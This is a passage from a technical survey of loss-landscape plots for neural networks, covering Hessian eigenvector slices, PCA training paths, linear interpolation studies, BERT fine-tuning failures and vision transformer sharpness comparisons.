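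Böttcher and Wheeler applied this to trained image classifiers. For ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights, the extreme eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4. The loss plot showed a minimum in the random plane but a saddle in the plane of eigenvectors. For DenseNet-121, with about 7 million weights, the extreme eigenvalues were 1,937.5 and −109.1. Moving about 0.2 units along the negative direction cut the training loss to less than a tenth of the lowest value in the random plot, but the loss on test images at that point was large. In the later chapter, they trained two small networks to fit a curve, and the eigenvector planes contained training losses 9% and 26% lower than the random planes did.

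This remedy brings back the rescaling problem. Böttcher and Wheeler don't apply filter normalisation to eigenvectors, because the Hessian already accounts for how the network is parameterised. But two networks that compute the same function can have different Hessians, so their eigenvector plots can differ. These plots also show the extremes of curvature, so they are a poor guide to typical directions. Random slices work well for average curvature, and fitting parabolas to them can give an estimate of the trace. In the examples above, though, this took between 1,000 and 10,000 random planes to get within about 2 to 4 of the true trace, which was 0 in one case and 600 in another.

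### Checking for hidden negative curvature

Li and colleagues themselves cautioned that, because of this averaging, a convex-looking plot means only that positive curvature dominates on average. But if any line in the plot curves downward at a point, the Hessian there must have a negative eigenvalue. Li and colleagues also described the plotted curvatures as weighted averages of the true curvatures, but Böttcher and Wheeler object that they are averages of the Hessian's entries. The derivation above shows that the curvature along any single line is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so the disagreement makes little difference to how one should read a plot.

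Li and colleagues checked whether their plots had missed negative curvature by computing the smallest and largest Hessian eigenvalues at each point and mapping the ratio |λ_min/λ_max|. The ratio was close to zero in regions that looked convex and large in regions that looked chaotic. For a DenseNet, it stayed below 1% over a large part of the plot. This is good evidence that the bowls in these plots did not hide steep descents. The same check would detect the 50 eigenvalues of −1,000 in the example, where the ratio is 1.

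However, the loss can still fall along a direction of negative curvature when the ratio is small. In Böttcher and Wheeler's measurements, it fell for both ResNet-56, where the ratio was 0.3%, and DenseNet-121, where it was 5.6%. The ratio is more informative about how fast gradient descent moves along that direction. At a learning rate of 2/λ_max, the stability limit, each step multiplies the displacement along the most negative direction by 1 + 2r, where r is the ratio. The displacement then doubles about every 35 steps at r = 1% and about every 116 steps at r = 0.3%.

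The ratio also doesn't depend on how many directions curve downward. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) defines a measure that does, negative spectral mass, which is the share of eigenvalues below −0.1% of the largest one. The table compares the measures for the examples above, all with 10⁸ weights and 100 eigenvalues equal to 1,000.

| Negative eigenvalues | Expected curvature of a random slice | Ratio | Negative spectral mass |
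|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 of −1,000 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.00005% |
| 10,000 of −5 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Neither measure includes the slope, and a map of the ratio covers only the points in the plotted plane. Li and colleagues also centred their maps on trained image classifiers, so their result may not carry over to transformers. Meterez and colleagues measured preconditioned curvature, the kind relevant to Adam. In a run with batches of 64 sequences, the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were significantly larger. These eigenvalues belonged almost entirely to one of the feed-forward matrices. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is nearly dead neurons, which rarely activate and so have gradients close to zero most of the time. Adam divides by a running average of the gradient's size, and when that average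 is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies the curvature. If they are right, the extreme values come mostly from Adam's rescaling, and the curvature of the raw landscape may be much less extreme.

The data used for the check matter as well. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights, but they call the result only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI trained it on. They also used short sequences of 64 tokens and only ten iterations of the eigenvalue solver. In *HessFormer* (2025), the negative eigenvalues of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, disappeared when the calculation used more of that data. Large negative eigenvalues remained when the calculation used text from a dataset the models had not trained on, however much of it was included. A check on unfamiliar text can therefore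 find negative curvature that the training loss doesn't have.

### Plotting the path of training

Random planes also miss the path of training, which is almost perpendicular to them. Using the line from the starting weights to the trained weights as one axis doesn't solve this if the other axis is random. Li and colleagues show that the random axis captures almost none of the movement, so the path looks misleadingly straight.

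Their alternative was to use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the weights varied most, and to plot along those. They recorded the weights after every pass over the data, subtracted the final weights, and took the first two principal components as axes. Since this plane captured 40% to 90% of the variation, they concluded that training paths lie in a space of very few dimensions. Early in training, the paths crossed the contours at right angles, as they would if the weights moved straight downhill. Later, in runs with small batches and weight decay, the paths circled the solution until the learning rate dropped.

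But a random walk, which takes each step in a new random direction and follows no landscape, can produce similar figures. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that for long walks in many dimensions, the k-th principal component accounts for a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variation. The first component accounts for about 61% and the second for 15%, so a plane of the two captures about 76%, well within the range that Li and colleagues measured for real training. Capturing most of the variation is therefore weak evidence that the landscape guides the weights along a simple path.

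The curves also look orderly. Along the k-th component, the walk follows cos(πkt/T), where t is the step and T is the total number of steps. The first component is half a cosine wave and the second is a full one. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which a reader could easily mistake for a path that swings around a valley.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared random walks with 150,000 training steps of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The paths looked almost identical, except that the first component accounted for more of the variation in ResNet-50's path than in a random walk, especially late in training. This suggests that the weights drifted in a consistent direction for long stretches. So PCA plots do contain some information about training, mainly in how far the first component's share of the variation exceeds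 its share in a random walk.

They also looked at random walks inside a bowl whose curvature differs between directions. A walk wanders furthest in the flattest directions, so these come to dominate the principal components after enough steps, even if there are relatively few of them. If training behaves similarly, a PCA plane will tend to leave out the steep directions that limit the learning rate.

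In *GradVis*, Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) went further, arguing that PCA always produces the same figure and so gives no useful information about training. The drift in ResNet-50 suggests this is an overstatement. They proposed plotting the path along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and compared this plane with a random plane and a PCA plane on a single 196-step run of LeNet, a small image classifier. The path barely moved on the random plane and spiralled into a minimum on the PCA plane. On the eigenvector plane, it ran down a slope and then moved slowly along a valley. At the end of the run, the loss looked convex in the eigenvector plane, but the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues, so the network was at a saddle point whose downward directions lay outside the plot.

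## Plots from the starting weights to the trained weights

The straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights is the interpolation path. Unlike a random direction, it contains all of the change that training made to the weights, and drawing it takes only two saved copies of the network. If θ₀ is the list of starting weights and θ_T the list of trained weights, the points on the path are

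θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T

with α running from 0 to 1. A weight that starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.10 is therefore 0.06 at α = 0.5. The plot shows the loss at 50 or 100 such points, with no training in between.

Convex functions are bowl-shaped, and any local minimum they have is also a global minimum. On a convex function, the loss never rises along a straight line towards the minimum. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) notes that researchers have for this reason used paths along which the loss steadily falls as a rough measure of how well-behaved a landscape is. But many non-convex functions also have such paths, and some of these functions are very hard to minimise.

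### Falling paths in early networks

*Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) introduced these plots because a learning curve, which plots the loss against training time, doesn't show why the loss stays constant for a long time. The weights could be stuck in a flat region, oscillating around a minimum or moving around the edge of a large obstacle.

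"Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems" tested seven models, including classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, an image classifier for CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network that predicted text. In nearly all of them, the loss fell smoothly in a roughly convex curve along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights. For one digit classifier, an evaluation of 200 points along the whole line and a closer look at its first and last 1% showed no small bumps. The two exceptions to the smooth fall were the CIFAR-10 network, which had a wide, low barrier near its starting weights, and a generative model, which had a separate local minimum with high error that training had passed around.

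The two-weight network from earlier sections, with loss (ab − 1)², has the same kind of path. On the straight line from a start very close to a = b = 0 to the solution a = b = 1, the loss is about (α² − 1)², where α is the fraction of the way along. It is 1 at the start, 0.88 a quarter of the way along, 0.56 halfway and 0.19 at three quarters. The loss falls slowly at first because the path starts near the saddle point at zero.

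Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that gradient descent succeeds on such tasks because they are "relatively easy to optimize". They argued that, given the right direction, a single coarse search along a line could accomplish much of the training. However, nobody knows that direction before training, and finding it among millions of dimensions is most of the problem. They also noted that they had chosen only networks that performed very well, and that extensive tuning may already have selected problems that gradient descent handles easily. A sample of successful runs cannot show whether the path looks different when training fails.

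Training does not follow the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights. In one digit classifier, the line accounted for at least two thirds of the length of the weight vector throughout training, but a substantial part lay outside it. In another, trained on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, a low but very steep ridge separated the smooth slope along the line from the narrow canyon where the weights stayed during training.

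### Plateaus and barriers in larger networks

Six years later, Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, with 100 points per path. He used a digit classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. He measured the loss on test images because evaluating it on all of ImageNet's training images at every point would have taken too much computation.

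The digit classifier behaved as before. In the two CIFAR-10 networks, the loss stayed close to its starting value along most of the path and fell only near the end, while the error rate remained at the level of random guessing. In ResNet-50, the loss didn't visibly fall until the last point. All four networks reached their standard accuracy, so a long flat stretch on the interpolation path did not mean that training had stalled. This flat stretch differs from a plateau in the learning curve because the weights never visit most of the points on the line.

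Frankle then drew paths from later points in training to the same final weights. The digit classifier had no barrier on any of them. For both CIFAR-10 networks, a barrier appeared on paths starting from about step 16 of 62,560, less than 0.03% of the way through training. For ResNet-50, it appeared from about step 256 of 112,590. The barriers disappeared again after 8,000 steps for VGG-16, 2,000 for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50.

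He offered two explanations. Either gradient descent takes poor steps early on that complicate the rest of training, or the path from the starting weights is trivial because an untrained network is so bad that almost any movement towards a trained one does no further harm. The second explanation fits the results of Lucas and colleagues below. If it is right, the starting weights are the least informative place to begin the line.

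### Does the shape of the path track success?

In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) trained many networks with different optimisers and settings, and checked whether the training loss ever rose along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights. The table shows their results for two-layer networks that classify images of digits or clothing. It includes only successful runs, meaning those that reached a training loss below 0.1. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using the mean and variance of the current batch.

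| Training method | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no batch normalisation | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Gradient descent, batch normalisation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Adam, no batch normalisation | 0% | 0% | no run succeeded | no run succeeded |
| Adam, batch normalisation | 17% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of successful runs that had a bump, meaning the loss rose somewhere on the path. Some cells contain as few as four runs, but overall, Adam, large learning rates and batch normalisation clearly made bumps more common among networks that trained well. On larger image classifiers, the largest rise in loss along the path averaged 0.016 with plain gradient descent and 0.626 with Adam. Since most transformers are trained with Adam, a bump on a transformer's path would be weak evidence that it was hard to train.

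Lucas and colleagues attribute the bumps to how far the weights move. As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's output for a given input traces a curve from its starting value to its final value. They proved that if the loss is the squared distance between the output and its target, and the curve ends at the target and turns less than 90 degrees in total, the loss falls along the whole path. For the loss to rise, the output must move in a direction at least 90 degrees away from the target's direction, and it must then turn back to reach the target. In their experiments, networks whose weights moved further had output curves that bent more, and more of their paths had bumps.

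They also drew lines from 15 unrelated random starts to the same trained weights. The loss fell steadily along these lines if it had done so along the original line, and showed bumps if it had not. The shape therefore seems to depend mostly on the trained weights and the region around them, and it gives little information about the weights from which the run began.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested more directly whether the shape of the loss along the path is related to the success of training. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, changing one part of the training at a time and usually doing ten runs per setting. They recorded both the shape of the loss along the path and the final accuracy on test images.

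| Change to training | Shape of the path | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights pretrained on ImageNet | No barrier | Better |
| Train on fewer images | No barrier | Worse |
| Remove batch normalisation | No barrier | Worse |
| Increase weight decay | Plateau | Worse |
| Fix the learning rate at 0.01 | Plateau | Better than at 0.1 or 0.001 |
| Fix the learning rate at 0.1 or 0.001 | No barrier | Worse than at 0.01 |

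Vlaar and Frankle concluded that the shape of the path does not reliably indicate test accuracy, because plateaus and paths without barriers each appeared with both better and worse results. The best amount of weight decay produced a plateau with a sudden drop near the end, while a smaller amount gave a steadily falling path and lower accuracy. With no weight decay, some random seeds gave a barrier and others did not. The results also contradict the explanation based on distance, because the highest fixed learning rate should have moved the weights furthest, yet the loss fell steadily along its path.

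A network can be easier to train and still have lower test accuracy. Training on fewer images has this effect, so the falling loss along that network's path fits the original reading. The pretraining results fit it too. So does an experiment in which Vlaar and Frankle first trained a network on randomly labelled images and then used the result as a starting point, without weight decay; the barrier grew and the final accuracy fell. The effects of changing the learning rate are harder to reconcile with the original reading.

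In some of their runs without weight decay, the path had a clear barrier. They then trained from the weights at the top of the barrier, where the loss was higher than at a random start. Training was faster, the final accuracy was higher, and the new path had no barrier. A high starting loss therefore does not always mean that training will be hard, and a point that looks like an obstacle in a plot can be a good place to start.

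### Why a path can be flat for reasons unrelated to difficulty

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, explain the long plateaus with arithmetic. Consider a classifier with r layers, small starting weights, and biases in its last layer that start at zero. Its output is a product of r layers of weights, plus the biases. On the interpolation path each layer's weights are about α times their trained values, so the product is about α^r times its trained value, whereas the biases, which the network adds at the end, are exactly α times theirs:

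output at α ≈ α^r × (trained weight signal) + α × (trained bias)

For ten layers, the signal halfway along the path is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, of its final size, while the bias is half its final size. Because the biases don't depend on the input, a network with a larger bias for one class assigns every image to that class until the signal outweighs the difference in biases. Until then, its error rate stays at that of random guessing. Suppose the trained signal favours the correct class by 10 and the largest bias exceeds that class's bias by 1. The signal then outweighs the difference once 10α^r is larger than α, which happens at α = 0.32 for three layers and at α = 0.77 for ten.

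The loss can plateau even without biases. For example, if a two-class classifier has r layers, no biases, and a trained output that favours the correct answer by 10, its loss at α is ln(1 + exp(−10α^r)). The loss falls from ln 2, about 0.693, at the start to below 0.0001 at the end. Halfway along, it has dropped to 0.079 in a two-layer network but only to 0.688 in a ten-layer one. Depth alone can produce this difference, whether or not the deeper network is harder to train.

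The biases for different classes grow apart even when every class has the same number of examples, because a network usually learns some classes before others. Once it has learned one class, it still gives that class some probability on images from classes it hasn't learned, and training corrects this by lowering the learned class's bias. The class learned last ends up with the largest bias. In a test with two digit classes, the network learned the digit 1 last, and the bias for 1 was larger.

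Wang and colleagues tested the explanation on a ten-layer digit classifier and on VGG-16, trained on small photographs in 100 categories. Networks trained without biases had a much shorter plateau in the error rate, or none. They then kept the networks that had biases and changed only how they drew the path, so that the biases in layer h grew as α^h, in step with the weights. This also shortened the plateau considerably. Both plots came from the same training runs, so the difference in plateau length can't reflect how hard the networks were to train.

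Neither change to the biases had much effect on the loss curve, as the example without biases suggests. Smaller starting weights and more layers lengthened the plateaus in both the loss and the error rate, but training succeeded in every setting.

The formula doesn't apply directly to transformers. With residual connections, the output is no longer a plain product of r layers, and layer normalisation cancels some changes in the scale of the weights. Many recent language models also have no biases. But ResNets also have residual connections, and Frankle found long plateaus in them.

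### Two functions that separate shape from difficulty

The experiments show that the shape of the path does not always match whether training succeeds. Wang and colleagues also constructed two functions for which this mismatch is provable.

The hard function is

f(x, z) = −T(x, x, x) + ‖x‖⁴ + z⁴

where x is a list of numbers, z is a single number, and T(x, x, x) is a weighted sum of products of three entries of x. Minimising it requires finding the direction of x in which T is largest. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of x.

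Suppose the path starts at x = 0 with z larger than about 1.06 and ends at the minimum. If T is scaled so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, the loss along the path is convex and always falls. For example, if the largest value of T in any direction is 1 and z starts at 1.1, the loss is 1.46 at the start, 0.06 halfway and −0.11 at the end. Nearly all of the fall comes from z, which is trivial to minimise, so the plot hides the hard part of the problem.

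The plot also doesn't show what gradient descent would do, since its smooth path is drawn to a minimum that is already known. At x = 0 the slope with respect to x is zero, so gradient descent from this start would shrink z towards zero, never move x, and finish at a loss of 0 instead of −0.11.

The easy function has two variables, x and y. With r for the distance from the origin, it is

f(x, y) = (1 − y/(3r)) · (r⁴ − 2r²)

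and f = 0 at the origin. Its landscape is a circular moat with a hill in the middle, and the moat is deepest at the point (0, −1). Gradient descent with small steps slides into the moat and then follows it round to the deepest point. Wang and colleagues state that this works from every start except the origin. In fact the slope is also zero at (0, 1), on the opposite side of the moat, so starts exactly on the line above the origin are a further exception. A random start has no chance of landing on that line.

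The straight line from the starting point (0.87, 0.5) to the minimum crosses the hill. The loss is −0.83 at the start, −0.51 halfway and −1.33 at the end, so it rises by about 0.32 before it falls, even though gradient descent solves this problem without trouble.

### Pretrained and random starts in BERT

The best-known plots of this kind for transformers are of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Users fine-tune BERT, which means they briefly continue training its pretrained weights on a specific task. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2019) compared fine-tuning with training the same 345-million-weight network from random starting weights. It used four tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, recognising paraphrases, and two versions of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

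The surfaces had two axes. One ran from the starting weights to the trained weights for the task being studied. The other ran from the same starting weights to the weights after training on a different task, rescaled to the same length as the first. Each axis had 40 points, with coefficients from −4 to 4, so the plot extended in each direction to four times the distance between the starting and trained weights.

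With pretrained weights, the loss fell smoothly from start to finish and the solution lay in a wide basin. With random weights, the surface was rougher and the basin narrower, and the projected training path crossed an obstacle on the paraphrase task. Hao and colleagues concluded that pretraining makes optimisation easier.

The learning curves independently support the conclusion drawn from the plots. The randomly initialised networks needed more steps to converge and tended to end with a higher training loss, even though they trained for 8 or 16 passes over the data and the pretrained ones for only 3 to 5. On the smaller of the two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the randomly initialised network's loss hardly fell during the first few passes.

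Two choices make the surfaces less informative about the starting weights than they seem. The plots held the task-specific layers at the top of the network fixed at their trained values, so the height of the surface at the starting point isn't the run's initial loss. The unit of distance in each plot is also the distance that its own run travelled. A short fine-tuning run probably moves the weights less than 16 passes from a random start do. If so, the same range of −4 to 4 covers less distance around the pretrained weights, which makes the basin there look wider.

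*Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) later found nearly the opposite. It plotted how the landscape changes between random and pretrained weights, and for most tasks the losses were far higher around the pretrained weights than around the random ones. In RoBERTa-Large, a successor of BERT, 1% of the pretrained network's weights accounted for 99% of the length of the gradient. Pretrained models are still easier to fine-tune, which suggests that a high, steep region around the starting weights need not be a problem if the slope leads to a good solution.

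Of these studies, only the one by Lucas and colleagues includes a transformer language model trained from random weights. They trained RoBERTa on Esperanto text from two random starts. The loss fell steadily from each start to both sets of trained weights. Both runs worked, so they don't show what the path of a failed run would look like.

### Failed and successful runs from the same start

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) compares failed fine-tuning runs with successful ones. When researchers fine-tune BERT several times on a small dataset, changing only the random seed, some runs learn nothing. Mosbach and colleagues counted a run as failed if its final accuracy was no better than always giving the most common answer.

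For each of three tasks, one study took the pretrained weights and the final weights of a failed run and a successful run, and plotted the loss on the plane through these three points. The plots used 40 points per axis and 128 training examples, and included every weight in the network. On all three tasks, the failed run had ended in a valley with a poor training loss, separated by a barrier from the successful run's minimum. A second map showed that the gradient was small all around the failed run.

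A barrier between two sets of trained weights isn't unusual, since Goodfellow and colleagues had already found barriers between pairs of solutions that both worked well. The valley's poor loss and small gradient are more informative, and Mosbach and colleagues supported them with measurements made during training. In ten failed runs on one task, the training loss stayed close to its starting value of around ln 2, the loss from guessing between two answers. In a failed run that they examined layer by layer, the gradients in the lower layers vanished. A successful run also had small gradients until about step 70, but by the end they were nearly a hundred times larger than those of the failed run.

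They also ruled out a common alternative explanation, that the datasets were too small. When they cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples and still made three passes over the data, many more runs failed. Almost all the failures disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset.

The strongest evidence is that Mosbach and colleagues could prevent the failures by restoring bias correction, a part of Adam that the usual recipe for BERT left out, and training for 20 passes instead of 3. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero, but the second builds up more slowly, so without the correction the early steps are too long. If the gradient were constant, the first step would be about 3 times as long as intended and the tenth about 6.5 times.

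The table shows the mean score and standard deviation over 25 seeds. The scores for the first task are accuracies, and always giving the most common answer would score 53. The scores for grammaticality are correlation coefficients times 100, and always giving the most common answer would score 0.

| Task | Usual recipe | With correction and longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
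| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

This makes a convincing case that the failures were an optimisation problem, and the plots are consistent with it. But nobody could have predicted from the plots which runs would fail. All the runs on a task started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which affects, for example, the starting values of the small output layer and the order of the examples. The landscape around the pretrained weights was therefore almost the same for failed and successful runs.

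Every plot in this section can be drawn only after the run has finished, because the trained weights define its line or plane. Such a plot can help explain why a run went wrong, for instance by showing that it ended in a poor valley. An engineer can't use it to decide whether to begin a run, and it doesn't show other directions that training might have taken.

### Recent language models

No study seems to have repeated either BERT experiment on a recent large language model. The closest is the work on basins by Chen, Wei and colleagues, who plotted Qwen2.5-7B along random and worst-case directions and along the directions in which three kinds of fine-tuning had moved its weights. The curves towards an official version of the model with a longer context window resembled those for random directions. The basin was narrower and steeper towards a version fine-tuned for one pass on a general set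 of instructions. Along the direction of the harmful fine-tuning described earlier, the safety score collapsed but the scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. These plots show benchmark scores instead of the training loss, and none of the fine-tuning runs had failed, so they concern what a model forgets rather than how hard it is to train.

The original test is still used on physics-informed networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard applied it to two example problems, as one of several tests, and concluded that the landscapes of these networks share many properties with those of image classifiers.

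In recent work on large transformers, straight lines mostly connect two trained models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures the barrier between independently trained models as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends. It first adjusts the models for the kinds of symmetry described earlier. If the barrier is low, averaging the two models' weights should give a working model. Neither end of the line is a set of starting weights, so the barrier is not evidence about how easily either model trained.

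## Comparing architectures by their plots

Loss landscape plots became famous through a comparison of architectures. Li and colleagues plotted image networks with and without skip connections and found a smooth bowl with them and a jagged surface without them. They argued that this helps explain why very deep networks train well only with skip connections. Other researchers have since made similar arguments about vision transformers and looped transformers. Such an argument works only if the networks differ in architecture alone, but in most of these studies they also differ in training recipe, plotted loss or capacity.

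### Plots with and without skip connections

Li and colleagues took ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers and made plain networks of the same depths by removing the residual connections, also called skip connections. They trained all six networks on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss around each network's trained weights along two random, filter-normalised directions.

At 20 layers, deleting the skip connections hardly changed the plot. At 56 layers, the plain network's surface became chaotic, with large areas where the slope did not point towards the minimum at the centre. At 110 layers, the plain network's loss rose very steeply in every plotted direction. The networks with skip connections kept a smooth basin at every depth, and the contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same width and shape at 20 layers as at 110. When Li and colleagues gave the 56-layer networks up to eight times as many filters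 per layer, the chaotic regions disappeared even without skip connections.

The plots roughly match how well the networks trained:

| Layers | Skip connections | Initial learning rate | Final training loss | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.29% | 7.37% |
| 20 | No | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.56% | 8.18% |
| 56 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.05% | 5.89% |
| 56 | No | 0.1 | 0.192 | 6.49% | 13.31% |
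| 56 | No | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.70% | 10.83% |
| 110 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.04% | 5.79% |
| 110 | No | 0.01 | 0.258 | 8.73% | 16.44% |

Both deep plain networks still classified more than 90% of their training images correctly, so a chaotic plot went with worse training but not with failure. The 56-layer plain network's training loss also depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the final loss was 0.024, about the same as for the 20-layer plain network, whose plot looked benign. At 0.1, it was eight times higher. Li and colleagues used the run at 0.1 when they repeated the 56-layer plot several times to check that the chaos was consistent. Those plots therefore show the loss around a poor solution, and they can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of a badly chosen learning rate.

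### What the basin implies about the starting weights

In all of Li and colleagues' plots, a low-loss basin with convex contours lay inside a high-loss region with irregular contours. A ten-class classifier with well-scaled random weights usually starts with a loss below 2.5, close to the ln 10 ≈ 2.3 of uniform guessing. In the ResNets and the shallow plain network, the basin rose to a loss of 4 or more, so Li and colleagues argued that a random start would probably lie inside it and that training might never enter the irregular region. In deep plain networks the basin was shallower, so the start would probably lie outside it, where the gradient gives little guidance. In support, they reported that a 156-layer plain network could not be trained, even with very low learning rates.

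The argument is an inference, because Li and colleagues centred every plot on trained weights, and such plots don't show the landscape where training begins. The trained weights retain little of their starting values. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight decay in these runs shrinks every weight by 0.005% per update. Over the roughly 58,650 updates before the first cut in the learning rate, this reduces the contribution of the starting weights to about 5% of its original size, and the momentum used in these runs reduces it further.

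A point with a loss of 2.3 also isn't necessarily inside the basin in the plot, and many such points may lie nowhere near it. If every weight in a plain ten-class network is zero, all classes get the same score and the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. That is far below 4, but the slope there is zero, as it is at the saddle point of the two-weight network, so gradient descent never moves.

The failure of the 156-layer network is good evidence that depth without skip connections can prevent training, and the very low learning rates make it unlikely that overshooting was the only cause. But it doesn't show that the network started in a chaotic region. The plotting method couldn't test this, because it centres each plot on trained weights and this network never trained. Plots around the random starting weights of all the networks would have been a more direct test.

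Comparing networks with and without skip connections is of limited use for transformers. Nearly all transformers have these connections, so they fall on the favourable side of the comparison, even when their training diverges or stalls.

### Two opposite findings about vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as tokens. Two studies compared its loss landscape with that of ResNets and reached opposite conclusions.

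Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained networks from scratch on ImageNet with only basic preprocessing. They compared the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (87 million weights) with ResNet-152 (60 million) and Mixer-B/16, which replaces attention with ordinary feed-forward layers. Filter-normalised plots around the trained weights showed much sharper minima for the vision transformer and the Mixer than for the ResNet. They supported the plots by measuring the sharpness and the average training loss after adding random Gaussian noise to the weights.

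They also trained three variants of the vision transformer. One had no softmax in its attention layers. Another used strong data augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images. The third used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that seeks out flat regions. At each update, SAM takes a small step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient at that worse point, and applies it to the original weights w:

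w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖)

| Network | Sharpness | Training loss | Training loss after noise | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 78.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6% |
| ViT-B/16 without softmax | 1,236.2 | 0.56 | 7.01 | 70.5% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644.4 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 66.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation | 1,659.3 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 79.6% |

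The noise nearly erased what the ordinary vision transformer had learned, since guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.91. But in the first four rows, sharper solutions have lower training loss. If "hard to train" means that the training loss stays high, these plots rank the networks in exactly the wrong order. They do rank accuracy on new images correctly, so here they reflect generalisation. Similarly, SAM made the landscape much flatter and raised accuracy, but it also raised the training loss from 0.65 to 0.82.

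Chen, Hsieh and Gong also argued that vision transformers are less trainable, using the condition number of the neural tangent kernel. This kernel describes how a gradient step on one training example changes the network's output on another. Its condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. When it is high, the network learns some patterns far more slowly than others. They estimated 2,801.6 for the ResNet, 4,205.3 for the vision transformer and 14,468 for the Mixer, and described the last two as diverging. But the vision transformer's value is only 1.5 times the ResNet's, and the Mixer had the lowest training loss despite having the highest value.

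The more persuasive link to trainability comes from a breakdown by layer. In the vision transformer, the largest eigenvalue was 300.4 for the patch embedding weights, 281.4 for the feed-forward layers and 179.8 for the attention layers. Other researchers had found that one training problem in vision transformers, sudden gradient spikes, begins in the embedding layer, which also has the highest curvature here. However, this curvature was measured at the end of training, and the spikes happen during it.

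In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) found the opposite. They trained vision transformers and ResNets for 300 passes over the data with strong augmentation, mostly on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 categories. The vision transformer's filter-normalised plot was flatter than the ResNet's. They also computed the five largest Hessian eigenvalues on batches of 16 images, at the end of warm-up and after 100, 200 and 300 passes. The vision transformer's eigenvalues were significantly smaller, but many were negative, especially early in training. The ResNet had only a few negative ones.

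Park and Kim attribute the poor performance of vision transformers on small datasets to the negative curvature, and they have good evidence against the usual explanation, overfitting. When they trained a vision transformer on smaller and smaller parts of the data, its training loss rose along with its test error, whereas a network that overfits has a low training loss. Two changes that reduced the number of negative eigenvalues also improved performance. Averaging the final vectors of all patches, instead of reading the prediction from one special token, raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Restricting attention to a window of 5 × 5 patches lowered both the training loss and the test error.

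These experiments are consistent with the idea that negative curvature slows training, but they don't isolate its effect, because each change also alters what the network can compute. The small batches may also exaggerate the negative curvature, since the HessFormer measurements on Pythia showed that some negative eigenvalues disappear when the calculation uses more of the training data. A larger training set reduced the number of negative eigenvalues early in training, and that effect is harder to dismiss.

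### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that affects a plot:

| | Chen, Hsieh and Gong | Park and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| Preprocessing | Basic | Strong augmentation |
| Point measured | End of training | End of warm-up and three later points |
| Plotted loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights |
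| Sharper network | Vision transformer | ResNet |

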